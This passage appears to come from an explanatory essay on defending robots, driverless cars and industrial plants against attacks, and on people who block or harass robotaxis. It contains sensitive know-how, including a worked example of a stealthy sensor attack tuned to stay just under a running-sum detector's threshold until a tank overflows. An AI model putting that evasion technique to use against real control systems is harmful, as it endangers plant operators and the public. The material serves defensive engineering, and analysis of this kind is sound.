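Deciding when the remaining risk is acceptable is harder. A main aim of the 2019 edition was to make hazardous events sufficiently unlikely, but road data cannot show how often someone will choose to block a car. For conditions that someone can create deliberately, engineers would do better to set a limit on the conditional risk, which is the expected harm per attempt.

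## Which technical defences work when the inputs are valid?

A limit on the expected harm per attempt is only useful if engineers can build a machine that meets it. Many published defences detect or resist false inputs, such as doctored signs and forged sensor readings. They do little when the inputs are real, as when a man stands at a taxi's bumper or a visitor asks a robot for a glass of water. For those attacks, engineers have to limit the harm a correct response can cause.

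### Classifiers that resist altered images

In adversarial training, developers attack a classifier while it is learning. Yan and Yin describe this as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [max L(f_θ(x′), y)], where each x′ is within ε of x

θ stands for the classifier's adjustable values, y is the correct label for the image x, and L measures the error. The inner step finds the altered image x′ that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce that error. The classifier learns to resist the attacks its developers can generate, but it may still fail against a better one.

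Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer, p_B the probability of the next most common one, and σ the amount of noise. No alteration smaller than R, measured as a straight-line distance, can then change the answer:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

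Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. A sticker that covers 100 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by 0.5 has a size of 8.7, more than 13 times the guaranteed distance. More noise increases R only as long as the classifier can still recognise the noisy images. The guarantee only covers whether the answer changes, so it doesn't help if the classifier was wrong to begin with.

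In 2025, Yan and Yin still called these two methods promising directions for defence. That same year, researchers deceived production cars with doctored signs, but they did not establish which defences the cars used.

### Comparing different sensors

A car can also compare sensors that work in different ways. A picture of a road on a screen may deceive a camera, but a LiDAR measures distances and would detect the flat screen. The attacker then has to deceive both sensors consistently, which is harder but may be possible, since Wan and colleagues cite research on making objects invisible to camera and LiDAR at once.

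The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian but only one to cause a needless stop. Requiring both sensors to detect the obstacle makes needless stops harder to cause but pedestrians easier to hide. In the simulation by Shimizu and colleagues, adding a camera let the car stop for a pedestrian even though an attacker had jammed its radar. When the obstacle is real, working sensors agree, so comparing their readings reveals no fault.

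### Checking readings against physics

If a valve lets water into a tank at a known rate, software can predict the next reading of the water level and compare it with the actual one. Engineers call the difference the residual, r. The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. A running-sum detector also adds up small differences:

S(next) = max(0, S + |r| − δ)

S starts at zero. When it exceeds a threshold, τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Engineers set the allowance δ just high enough that ordinary sensor noise does not make S keep growing. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the usual trade-off, in which a low threshold causes frequent false alarms and a high one misses attacks.

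In this invented example, the detector receives one reading a second, δ is 2 mm and τ is 10 mm:

| Second | Normal noise: r, then S | Crude attack: r, then S | Careful attack: r, then S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 5, 3 | 12, 10 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 6 | 2, 10 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 5, 9 | 2, 10 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 5, 12 (alarm) | 2, 10 |

A detector that checks only for single residuals above 12 mm would miss both attacks. The running sum, S, detects the crude attack in the fourth second. The careful attacker immediately raises S to the threshold, then adds 2 mm to the error every second. Each prediction starts from the previous false reading, so the errors accumulate. After 145 seconds, the reported level is 30 cm too low.

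Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, tested detectors against an attacker who knows each detector's model, test and threshold. They measured how far he could push the process in a given time without raising an alarm, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. A detection rate would be useless here because this attacker always adjusts his attack to avoid an alarm.

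The researchers ran the attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant. One of its tanks overflows at 1.1 metres, and the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres. To cause a spill, an attacker must therefore make the reported level at least 30 centimetres too low before it reaches 0.8 metres. With the running-sum detector, the researchers found a threshold that prevented a spill and caused one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The single-reading detector could prevent a spill only with a very low threshold, which caused many more false alarms.

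Urbina and colleagues consider one alarm every 170 minutes tolerable, but that is more than eight a day from one tank. Their estimate of the alarm rate is also rough, because they based it on eight hours of normal operation, long enough for only about three alarms at that rate.

The results for acidity were less encouraging. The plant adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and water below pH 5 damages its filters, pipes and sensors. In a first round of simple attacks, the running-sum detector caught every attack, including one on the acid pump that the single-reading detector missed. But the attacker who knew the threshold could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes with two of the three prediction models. With the most detailed model, the attack took more than five minutes but still succeeded. The delay helps only if a person or another safeguard acts in time.

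Defenders can make such attacks harder by adding a small secret variation, called a watermark, to the machine's commands and checking that the sensors register its effect. An attacker who replays old readings would not reproduce that effect. But the watermark also disturbs the process, and *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that the loss of control performance may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

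### When the readings are true

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 7 metres behind an attacker who has just braked to 18. The car's software predicts a gap of 6.8 metres a tenth of a second later. The radar measures 6.8 metres, so r is zero. The attacker can repeat this until the cars behind him crash, and S will stay near zero because the radar is right every time.

The same applies to the visitor's glass of water, because the robot's motors move its arm as the model predicts until the arm hits something. Unlike the attacker in the water plant, who has to work slowly to stay below the threshold, an attacker who uses valid inputs can act as abruptly as he likes.

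Engineers could also predict how drivers normally behave and treat sudden braking as suspicious. This might help investigators afterwards, but it would not settle how the following car should react. Innocent drivers also brake hard, and a car that is too close has to respond whatever the reason for the braking.

### Keeping more distance

A longer gap gives the following car more time to respond. In the *D4+* simulations, the attacker who chose his own braking pattern did worst at set gaps of 11 metres or more. This defence assumes that the car's brakes and reaction time are good enough for the gap, and it reduces how many cars a road can carry. If cars 5 metres long travel at 20 metres per second with 7-metre gaps, each lane could in theory carry 6,000 cars an hour. With two-second gaps, it could carry 1,600. Other drivers may also move into a long gap and shorten it.

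Sideways margins can have the opposite effect. Apollo's 0.4-metre margins made the car stop in a clear lane, and Autoware's were three times as wide. With the car width that Apollo assumed, 2.11 metres, a car can pass along a 2.7-metre lane with objects at both edges only if the margin is at most:

(2.7 − 2.11) / 2 = 0.295 metres

Wan and colleagues suggest margins that vary with speed. A car could then slow to walking pace and pass the boxes with 0.25 metres on each side, but they did not test this. The right margin could also depend on the size of the car and the state of the road.

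Smaller margins would address only three of the eight design weaknesses they found. The other five came from how the software predicted what drivers, pedestrians or parked bicycles would do. Apollo, for instance, could treat a bicycle up to 5 metres from the centre of a lane as waiting to enter a junction, although even a motorway lane typically extends only 1.8 metres either side of its centre. A better rule might check whether the bicycle has a rider, but then the camera would have to recognise riders reliably.

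Wan and colleagues also propose detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects, but they did not test this either. Boxes on both sides of a street might have been placed by an attacker or put out for recycling, and the car has to get past them safely in both cases.

### Checking that a safe stop remains possible

The safety filters that Bao and colleagues attacked check only the current step. A look-ahead filter also checks whether the robot could still stop safely after carrying out a command, and rejects the command if it could not.

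The hypothetical robot described earlier can brake at 1 m/s². After an errand left it 1.42 metres from an obstacle, it accelerated towards the obstacle and hit it. Its filter engaged at 1.2 m/s, when the robot was already too close to stop, so a look-ahead filter has to intervene earlier.

Suppose the filter checks commands every tenth of a second and requires the robot to be able to stop at least 10 centimetres from the obstacle. When the robot reaches 1.1 m/s, it has 81.5 centimetres of clearance. The filter compares three commands:

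| Command for the next 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Clearance afterwards | Stopping distance | Room left after stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 1.2 m/s | 70 cm | 72 cm | −2 cm | Reject |
| Hold the speed | 1.1 m/s | 70.5 cm | 60.5 cm | 10 cm | Accept |
| Brake fully | 1.0 m/s | 71 cm | 50 cm | 21 cm | Accept |

The robot can hold its speed for one more step and must then brake. It stops 10 centimetres from the obstacle, so the errand no longer causes a collision. Here, the restriction lowers the robot's top speed only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.1 m/s.

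The calculation assumes that the robot can brake at 1 m/s². *Physical AI* notes that a camera image can leave an object's mass and friction uncertain. If a heavy tray might halve the robot's braking, the filter has to allow for that on every trip, and the top speed over the same distance falls to about 0.94 m/s. *Physical AI* also notes that the surroundings keep changing while a robot senses and computes. At 1.1 m/s, the robot travels another 11 centimetres for each tenth of a second of delay. If the obstacle is a person who may walk towards the robot, the filter needs a larger margin still.

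One way to build this check is reachability analysis, which calculates in advance the states from which some manoeuvre avoids a collision. This is practical for a robot moving in a straight line, whose state consists of a position and a speed. On a coarse grid with ten values for each, there are 100 states to examine. An arm with seven joints has a position and a speed for each joint, which gives 100 trillion states on the same grid, so engineers need approximations.

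The filter can save computation by preparing one backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and checking only whether that manoeuvre would still work after each command. This makes the robot more cautious than necessary, because the filter will reject some commands that would be safe if the robot swerved instead.

The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, which may contain a neural network, with a simpler backup. The advanced controller normally runs the machine, but a monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup can't recover. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the neural network. The design protects against unsafe commands whatever their cause, as long as the monitor has accurate data about the machine and its surroundings. An attacker may still be able to slow the machine down by provoking repeated switches.

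Even defining a safe stop is difficult for humanoid robots because, as Bao and colleagues point out, freezing or moving to a fixed recovery pose can make them fall or hit something. Bao and colleagues believe that only a predictive filter that guarantees a safe command will always remain available can eliminate their attack. They describe this as an open research problem and did not build or test such a filter.

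These filters also don't prevent needless stops, because a look-ahead filter always permits a car to stop. The taxi in San Francisco could stop safely throughout the attack, and PlanFuzz's boxes make a car stop when it doesn't need to.

### Limits on speed, force and requests

If the robot's motors limited it to 0.5 m/s, the longer run-up would no longer matter, because the robot would have ample room to stop when its filter engaged, as long as it braked fully. A speed limit doesn't depend on predicting where the attacker will send the robot. But a 10-metre journey would take at least 20 seconds, instead of about eight at 1.2 m/s. The limit also wouldn't prevent some failures of real humanoids, such as those caused by conflicting safety rules.

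Limiting motor force reduces injuries when a robot hits someone, but weaker motors also brake less strongly. If the invented robot could brake at only 0.5 m/s², its original filter would find no acceptable command even in the slow approach at 0.3 m/s. Padding or joints that give way would therefore be better, because they limit the force of contact without weakening the brakes.

Bao and colleagues' most practical proposal is to forbid users from inserting errands into tasks the robot has already scheduled. An attacker would then have to make his request before the robot schedules the task he wants to disrupt, and they argue that he cannot predict future tasks. This argument is less convincing in a hospital that delivers medicine at the same time every day. The rule would also prevent a nurse from asking the robot to pick something up on its way. Bao and colleagues did not test how many attacks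 the rule would prevent.

A hospital could instead send the robot back to its starting pose after every errand. By the definition of the attack, the robot can complete its original task from there. However, the return might itself cause a collision, so the robot would have to check that movement too.

Rejecting errands near obstacles would probably help less than expected. Bao and colleagues did not find more attacks when they started their searches near obstacles. Random search succeeded in 35.0 per cent of trials, down from 35.2, and SIREN, their guided search tool, succeeded in 60.1 per cent, down from 65.5.

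Simulating each errand together with the task that follows may be more effective. SIREN's searches averaged 61 minutes for 125 trials, or about half a minute per trial, so checking a single request this way might be fast enough for a delivery robot. But the simulation would need accurate obstacle positions, and people might move before the robot arrived.

### Confirmation and interlocks

Some safety responses are dangerous enough that a machine should require a second kind of evidence before triggering them. A system that floods a room with gas to smother a fire could release the gas only when it detects both smoke and heat, but sound the alarm as soon as it detects either. An attacker who forges one detector's messages, or blows smoke into the room, would then cause an evacuation but not release the gas.

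Requiring extra evidence makes a system miss more real dangers and respond later. If each of two detectors independently misses 2 per cent of real fires, a system that needs both will miss about 4 per cent. In the tests by Shimizu and colleagues, cars that needed more radar detections before braking crashed more often. Confirmation suits responses that can wait a few seconds, and it works only if the attacker cannot produce both signs. It would not have freed the taxi, because more sensors would also have confirmed that the man was there.

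A mechanical interlock limits the machine without relying on its software. A relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough to push it, and a metal stop keeps a robot's joint from turning too far. These devices work against false readings, harmful requests that the system permits, and even a complete takeover of the software, provided the attacker cannot tamper with the devices themselves.

Urbina and colleagues could let the tank at the water treatment plant overflow because the plant had drains to carry the water away. They did not run hidden attacks on the pumps, because rapid switching would have damaged the pumps. A hardware timer that kept a pump off for a minute after each stop would prevent such damage whatever the software commanded, but it would also delay an urgent restart.

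Interlocks are difficult to adapt to different tasks, and some create a new way to stop the machine. If opening a gate cuts a robot's power, anyone who can reach the gate can stop the robot. Engineers should examine what happens if someone triggers an interlock on purpose, just as they would for a safety response in software.

### What does it mean if testers find no attack?

Before releasing a machine, developers can run the same kinds of simulated search that found many of these attacks. If a search finds an attack, they can fix that specific case and then rerun it to check the fix.

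A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. A developer who had used only the general-purpose tool that PlanFuzz outperformed might have concluded that the planners were safe. Search time also depends on the tool's design. PlanFuzz's average rose from 46 seconds to 208 when Wan and colleagues removed its measure of how close the planner was to a wrong decision, and to 165 when they removed its rules for placing objects.

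Even a good search can miss an attack that exists. The version of SIREN that started near obstacles found no attack in two of 40 scenarios, even though Bao and colleagues had selected only scenarios in which they had already confirmed one. Their first experiment tried errands at points 5 centimetres apart, so it could have missed a dangerous spot between two points. Wan and colleagues say that a search can stop too early or get stuck among similar arrangements, and that it covers only the road layouts its developers provide.

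Random testing gives limited assurance against an attacker. If 125 randomly chosen errands all prove harmless, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.4 per cent of possible errands are dangerous. That figure may be useful for assessing the risk of accidents, but an attacker who can simulate the robot needs to find only one dangerous errand, which he can then request every day.

A mathematical proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases that nobody thought to test. Wan and colleagues mention symbolic execution, which analyses whole ranges of inputs at once and could in principle identify every arrangement of objects that stops a car. This technique is hard to apply to programs as large as real driving software.

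A proof can also fail to protect people because its assumptions are wrong. The safety filters that Bao and colleagues attacked had mathematical guarantees, but these held only for suitable settings. Developers therefore need to test a proof's assumptions on the real machine and repeat their searches after every change. For example, if they reduce Apollo's margins so that the car can pass roadside boxes, they should check that it does pass them and that it avoids a cyclist who wobbles towards it.

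## Can a machine that always yields be protected from people who exploit it?

Smaller margins might get a car past roadside boxes, but they would not have freed the taxi in San Francisco in January 2026, because a person was blocking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can help predict when people will take advantage of a car that always stops for them and what might discourage them.

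### When blocking a car pays

Suppose a person gains b by blocking a car and would suffer harm h if the car hit him, which happens with probability p. If he considers nothing else, blocking pays when:

b > p × h

A pedestrian in a hurry gains a few seconds by stepping in front of a car. Suppose that gain is worth 1 to him and the harm of being hit is 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times, his expected harm is 10, so he waits. If an automated car fails once in 100,000 times, his expected harm is 0.1, so he steps out. If the car always stops, the risk is zero, and any gain, however small, is reason enough to block it.

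Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed such encounters using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in his model gave way to a human driver but claimed the right to cross in front of a self-driving car, and won.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines a city where self-driving cars always yield. Pedestrians would cross wherever they liked, cyclists would cut in front of cars, and driving through a dense centre would become slow. He thinks planners could welcome this and give more streets over to walking. Or they could keep traffic moving by removing crossings, fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, but that would restrict every pedestrian because some take advantage of the cars.

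A pedestrian can exploit a car's caution only if he knows that it drives itself. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball expected people to be unable to tell at first. That uncertainty does little to protect a robotaxi whose driver's seat is visibly empty.

The car also needs room to brake. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, define a "crash zone" in which neither the car nor the pedestrian can prevent a collision. If the car travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at rate a, the zone extends this far in front of it:

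d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 12 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and hard braking at 7 m/s². It may hit someone who steps out closer than that. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a man filmed in September 2026 hiding behind a pole and then jumping in front of a Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi. The car stopped every time he entered the road, but a driver behind it got stuck and had to change lanes.

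A stationary car has no crash zone, because v is zero. In the attack on a Waymo passenger in May 2026, the car was waiting at a red light when a man took hold of its front bumper, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*. He ran almost no risk of being hit.

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could put a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet and leave, and the car would not move. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car can't pass. A cone is easier to deal with than a person because a passenger or passer-by can lift it off, but someone who also threatens the passengers can keep them from removing it.

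### What if the car sometimes refused to stop?

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) worked out how a car should behave if it played chicken as well as possible. In their model, called sequential chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles. They take turns simultaneously, and in each turn both choose to advance one square or two. Slowing down costs time, but arriving together costs both of them much more. If the car is y squares from the point and the pedestrian is x squares away, the next turn leads to one of four positions:

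(y − 1, x − 1), (y − 1, x − 2), (y − 2, x − 1) or (y − 2, x − 2)

The researchers work backwards from the possible endings, in which one player has passed or both have crashed. The value of each position depends on the values of the four positions that can follow it. If the players can signal their intentions only by where they are, the best strategies include a small chance that neither yields and they collide.

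The inequality for blocking gives a simpler version of the same result. A pedestrian who gains 1 by not waiting and would lose 10,000 in a collision has a reason to wait only if p is above one in 10,000. A car that never takes that risk might make no progress on a busy street. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical, and point out that a court might regard a resulting death as premeditated. They propose smaller penalties that the car could impose more often. If the car penalised every second person who pushed in front of it, a penalty worth just over 2 would deter the hurried pedestrian. They mention sounding the horn and spraying water, but prefer driving close enough to make the person uncomfortable.

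These penalties might work on people who want to get past the car. In the laboratory, pairs of people walking towards each other behaved as if a collision were about as bad as a three-second delay. In virtual reality, people facing a simulated car accepted almost any delay to avoid a crash. Camara and Fox consider the virtual-reality result more realistic, because people in the laboratory knew they were safe and may have treated the task as a competition.

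Neither experiment included someone who wanted to keep the car from moving. A man trying to frighten the passengers may enjoy setting off the horn, and a car that moves close to him no longer has the distance it needs to stop safely. Sequential chicken also assumes both players keep moving forwards, so it can't represent a man who stands at the bumper for ten minutes.

### Punishing people afterwards

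A fine could replace the threat of injury. If a person who blocks a car faces a fine f with probability q, and the car will not hit him, blocking pays when:

b > q × f

If a person gains 1 by exploiting a car that always yields, and the fine is worth 200, any chance of punishment above 0.5 per cent should deter him. The car can still yield to everyone, and the authorities can investigate before they decide whether he did anything wrong.

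A series of attacks in Denver suggests that even a low probability of punishment can be hard to achieve. According to a police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), a man stopped in front of Waymo cars, placed traffic cones around them and threw eggs. Waymo counted at least 30 such attacks, and its investigator reported seven to the police. Prosecutors declined to file charges. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, their spokesman said that no crime had taken place because the eggs had done no damage.

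By late November, police still had not publicly identified the man, although they knew his car belonged to a fleet available to Lyft drivers. Prosecutors had begun collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for other ways to stop him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. He may still face a penalty, but he had little reason to expect one after 30 attacks without any.

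Prosecution doesn't deter everyone. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man over four attacks on Waymo cars. They alleged that he was out on bail or awaiting trial on other charges at the time, including one for damaging a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. In one attack, he allegedly stamped on the windscreen until it caved in while a passenger was inside.

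An angry person may value the attack much more than a pedestrian values a few seconds. If his gain is 50, the fine of 200 deters him only when the chance of punishment is above 25 per cent. If his gain is over 200, the fine won't deter him even if punishment is certain. A drunk person may not think about punishment at all, and wearing a mask makes punishment less likely.

The cameras on a robotaxi should make punishment more likely, but only if the police get the footage. Sherman Watson, the passenger in the May attack, asked Waymo for the video. Waymo refused because it saw no proper legal justification for his request, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). The police classified the attack as malicious mischief and, by Barmann's account, could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo pressed charges. Waymo therefore had considerable control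 over whether anyone would investigate the attack, even though its passenger was the one in danger.

A city could require robotaxi companies to give the police footage whenever a passenger reports an attack. This would make attackers more likely to be punished without changing how the car drives. Punishment should be limited to people who trap or threaten passengers, because a fine for delaying a car would also punish someone who was slow to load a wheelchair. Camara and Fox mention reports that Shenzhen, China, has tested using face recognition to fine jaywalkers, which shows how far automatic enforcement could spread.

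### Could the car recognise an attacker and push past?

Punishment comes too late to protect passengers during an attack, so the car could instead try to recognise hostility and drive off even with someone in its way. The software would have to be extremely accurate, because almost everyone who stands near a stopped car is harmless.

Suppose a fleet makes a million stops near people, and one of them involves a real attack. The software recognises that attack but also sees hostility in 0.1 per cent of the harmless stops:

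999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The fleet would make about 1,000 wrong decisions to move near innocent people for every correct one. Most of these people would probably jump out of the way, but if the cars injured only one in 100, ten innocent people would be hurt for each taxi whose passengers escaped. Waymo made 15 million trips in 2025, according to Griffith. If each trip included one stop near a person, the same error rate would produce 15,000 wrong decisions a year.

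For half of the alarms to be real, the software could raise only one false alarm per million harmless stops. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need about three million harmless stops without a false alarm. It might have to repeat the test after each software update.

Harmless people can look hostile. Someone may bang on a self-driving car's window and shout because a child has fallen behind the car. A robber who knows what the software looks for could avoid looking hostile by standing calmly in front of the car while his accomplice tries the doors.

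A call for help from the passengers would be useful extra evidence. If passengers called in one of every 1,000 harmless stops, and their calls were unrelated to the software's mistakes, requiring both signals would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about one. In practice the errors would often coincide, since the man banging on the window would probably frighten the passengers too. The combined signal is still good enough for responses that do little harm if it is wrong, such as saving the footage or connecting the passengers to a support worker.

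Waymo has made its cars somewhat more assertive since they first appeared in San Francisco, as SFist notes, but they remain very cautious when pedestrians are near a crossing. Assertiveness in ordinary traffic can help with the freezing robot problem without requiring the car to judge that someone is an enemy and drive at him.

### What Waymo does for its passengers

In January, Waymo's support staff refused to direct the car away. They told the passengers they would be all right with the doors locked, and stayed on the phone throughout. Waymo's software does not let a passenger climb into the driver's seat and take over. A spokeswoman told Griffith that such incidents were rare.

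Waymo responded similarly in May. World Journal reports that a remote assistant noticed the car wasn't moving and called the police, but the support staff could not tell Watson when officers would arrive. When he asked them to move the car, they refused because someone was blocking it. Barmann says the attack lasted about ten minutes, during which Watson could not even sound the horn.

The policy protects Waymo as well as bystanders. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* predicted enormous legal problems for the industry if an automated car saw a pedestrian and hit him anyway. If a support worker ordered a car forward and it injured someone, Waymo would be directly responsible, whereas it can blame an attacker for a broken window. Besides its concern for people in the street, the company therefore has a reason to be more cautious than its passengers might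 want.

Locked doors protect passengers better against attackers who want to get in than against attackers who start a fire. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco surrounded an empty Waymo and threw a firework inside. A passenger would have had to get out among the attackers.

A company can also keep its cars away from places where it expects trouble. Waymo temporarily stopped serving downtown Los Angeles in June 2025, after protesters set several of its cars on fire. Suspending service protects passengers without requiring a car to judge anyone's intentions, but residents lose the service. It also gives people who want robotaxis out of their neighbourhood a reason to attack the cars.

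### Do passengers feel safer with a driver?

Watson thought he was going to die, and Doug Fulop, one of the passengers in January, stopped using Waymo for a while. Fulop told Griffith he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

Other passengers reached the opposite conclusion. Five men on electric bicycles surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe inside, partly because the cameras were recording the men, and he thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Jeff Hunley was in the car that the man in Denver pelted with eggs. He was more shocked than scared, and he doubted that the man had noticed him.

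In 2024, Amina Green felt trapped when two men stood in front of her Waymo and harassed her. She still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing, because some of those drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable in other ways. An analysis of blocked cars can easily leave out this risk from human drivers.

Journalists chose these few people to interview, so their experiences don't show what most passengers think. Nobody got into Sorman-Nilsson's car, and Hunley's attacker threw only eggs, but Watson watched the windscreen crack in front of him. A company could reduce the danger in attacks like the one on Watson without giving up the advantages that Green and Sorman-Nilsson valued.

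### Ways out of a blocked car

| Option | Whom it protects | Whom it endangers | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow retreat | Passengers, if one side of the car is clear | Cyclists and children behind the car | Pranksters could make cars back into traffic |
| Passenger control | Passengers who can drive and stay calm | Everyone nearby if a passenger panics | An attacker who gets in could drive the car at people |
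| Remote driving | Passengers, including those who cannot drive | People whom the remote driver sees too late | Someone could break into the link and take the car |
| Faster police response | Passengers and bystanders | People elsewhere who also need the police | False reports could send armed officers to a harmless car |

A slow retreat would let the car leave in any clear direction while keeping the rule against driving at people. Watson's attacker was holding the front bumper on a nearly empty street, so reversing might have worked. Robotaxis can already back out of some dangerous places. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that reversed through a lowered crossing gate in November 2026 to clear the tracks. The gate was damaged, but no collision with a train was reported. Reversing in a crowd would be a much harder decision.

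Full passenger control has the most serious drawbacks. A robotaxi's passengers may be drunk, unable to drive or too frightened to think clearly, and some may be dangerous themselves. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Waymo called the police in September 2026 after noticing two passengers handling an assault rifle in one of its cars. Some vehicles, such as the Cybercab, also have no steering wheel or pedals. A horn button would be much safer, because the worst a passenger could do with it is make noise. It might not scare off a determined attacker, but it could attract help.

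A remote driver is less likely to panic than a passenger, but has to rely on cameras and a radio link. If the picture arrives half a second late while the car is moving at 10 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres before the driver sees someone step in front of it. Remote drivers could also be too busy to help everyone. Waymo cars blocked streets across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and again on 4 July 2026. An attacker who chose a night like that might find no remote driver free to take control.

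Faster police response doesn't require the car to move near anyone, and it makes punishment more likely. But the attacks on Fulop, Watson and Sorman-Nilsson lasted only about five to ten minutes, so officers would have to arrive very quickly. The car could help them arrive sooner by sending its location and live video as soon as a passenger asked for help. A dispatcher who could see the video would also be harder to fool with a false report.

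Stronger glass would give the police more time. The attacker in May struck a laminated window, which has a plastic layer that holds the glass together when it cracks. Laminated windows also make it harder for rescuers to reach passengers after a crash, so the doors would need a release that rescuers could use but an attacker could not.
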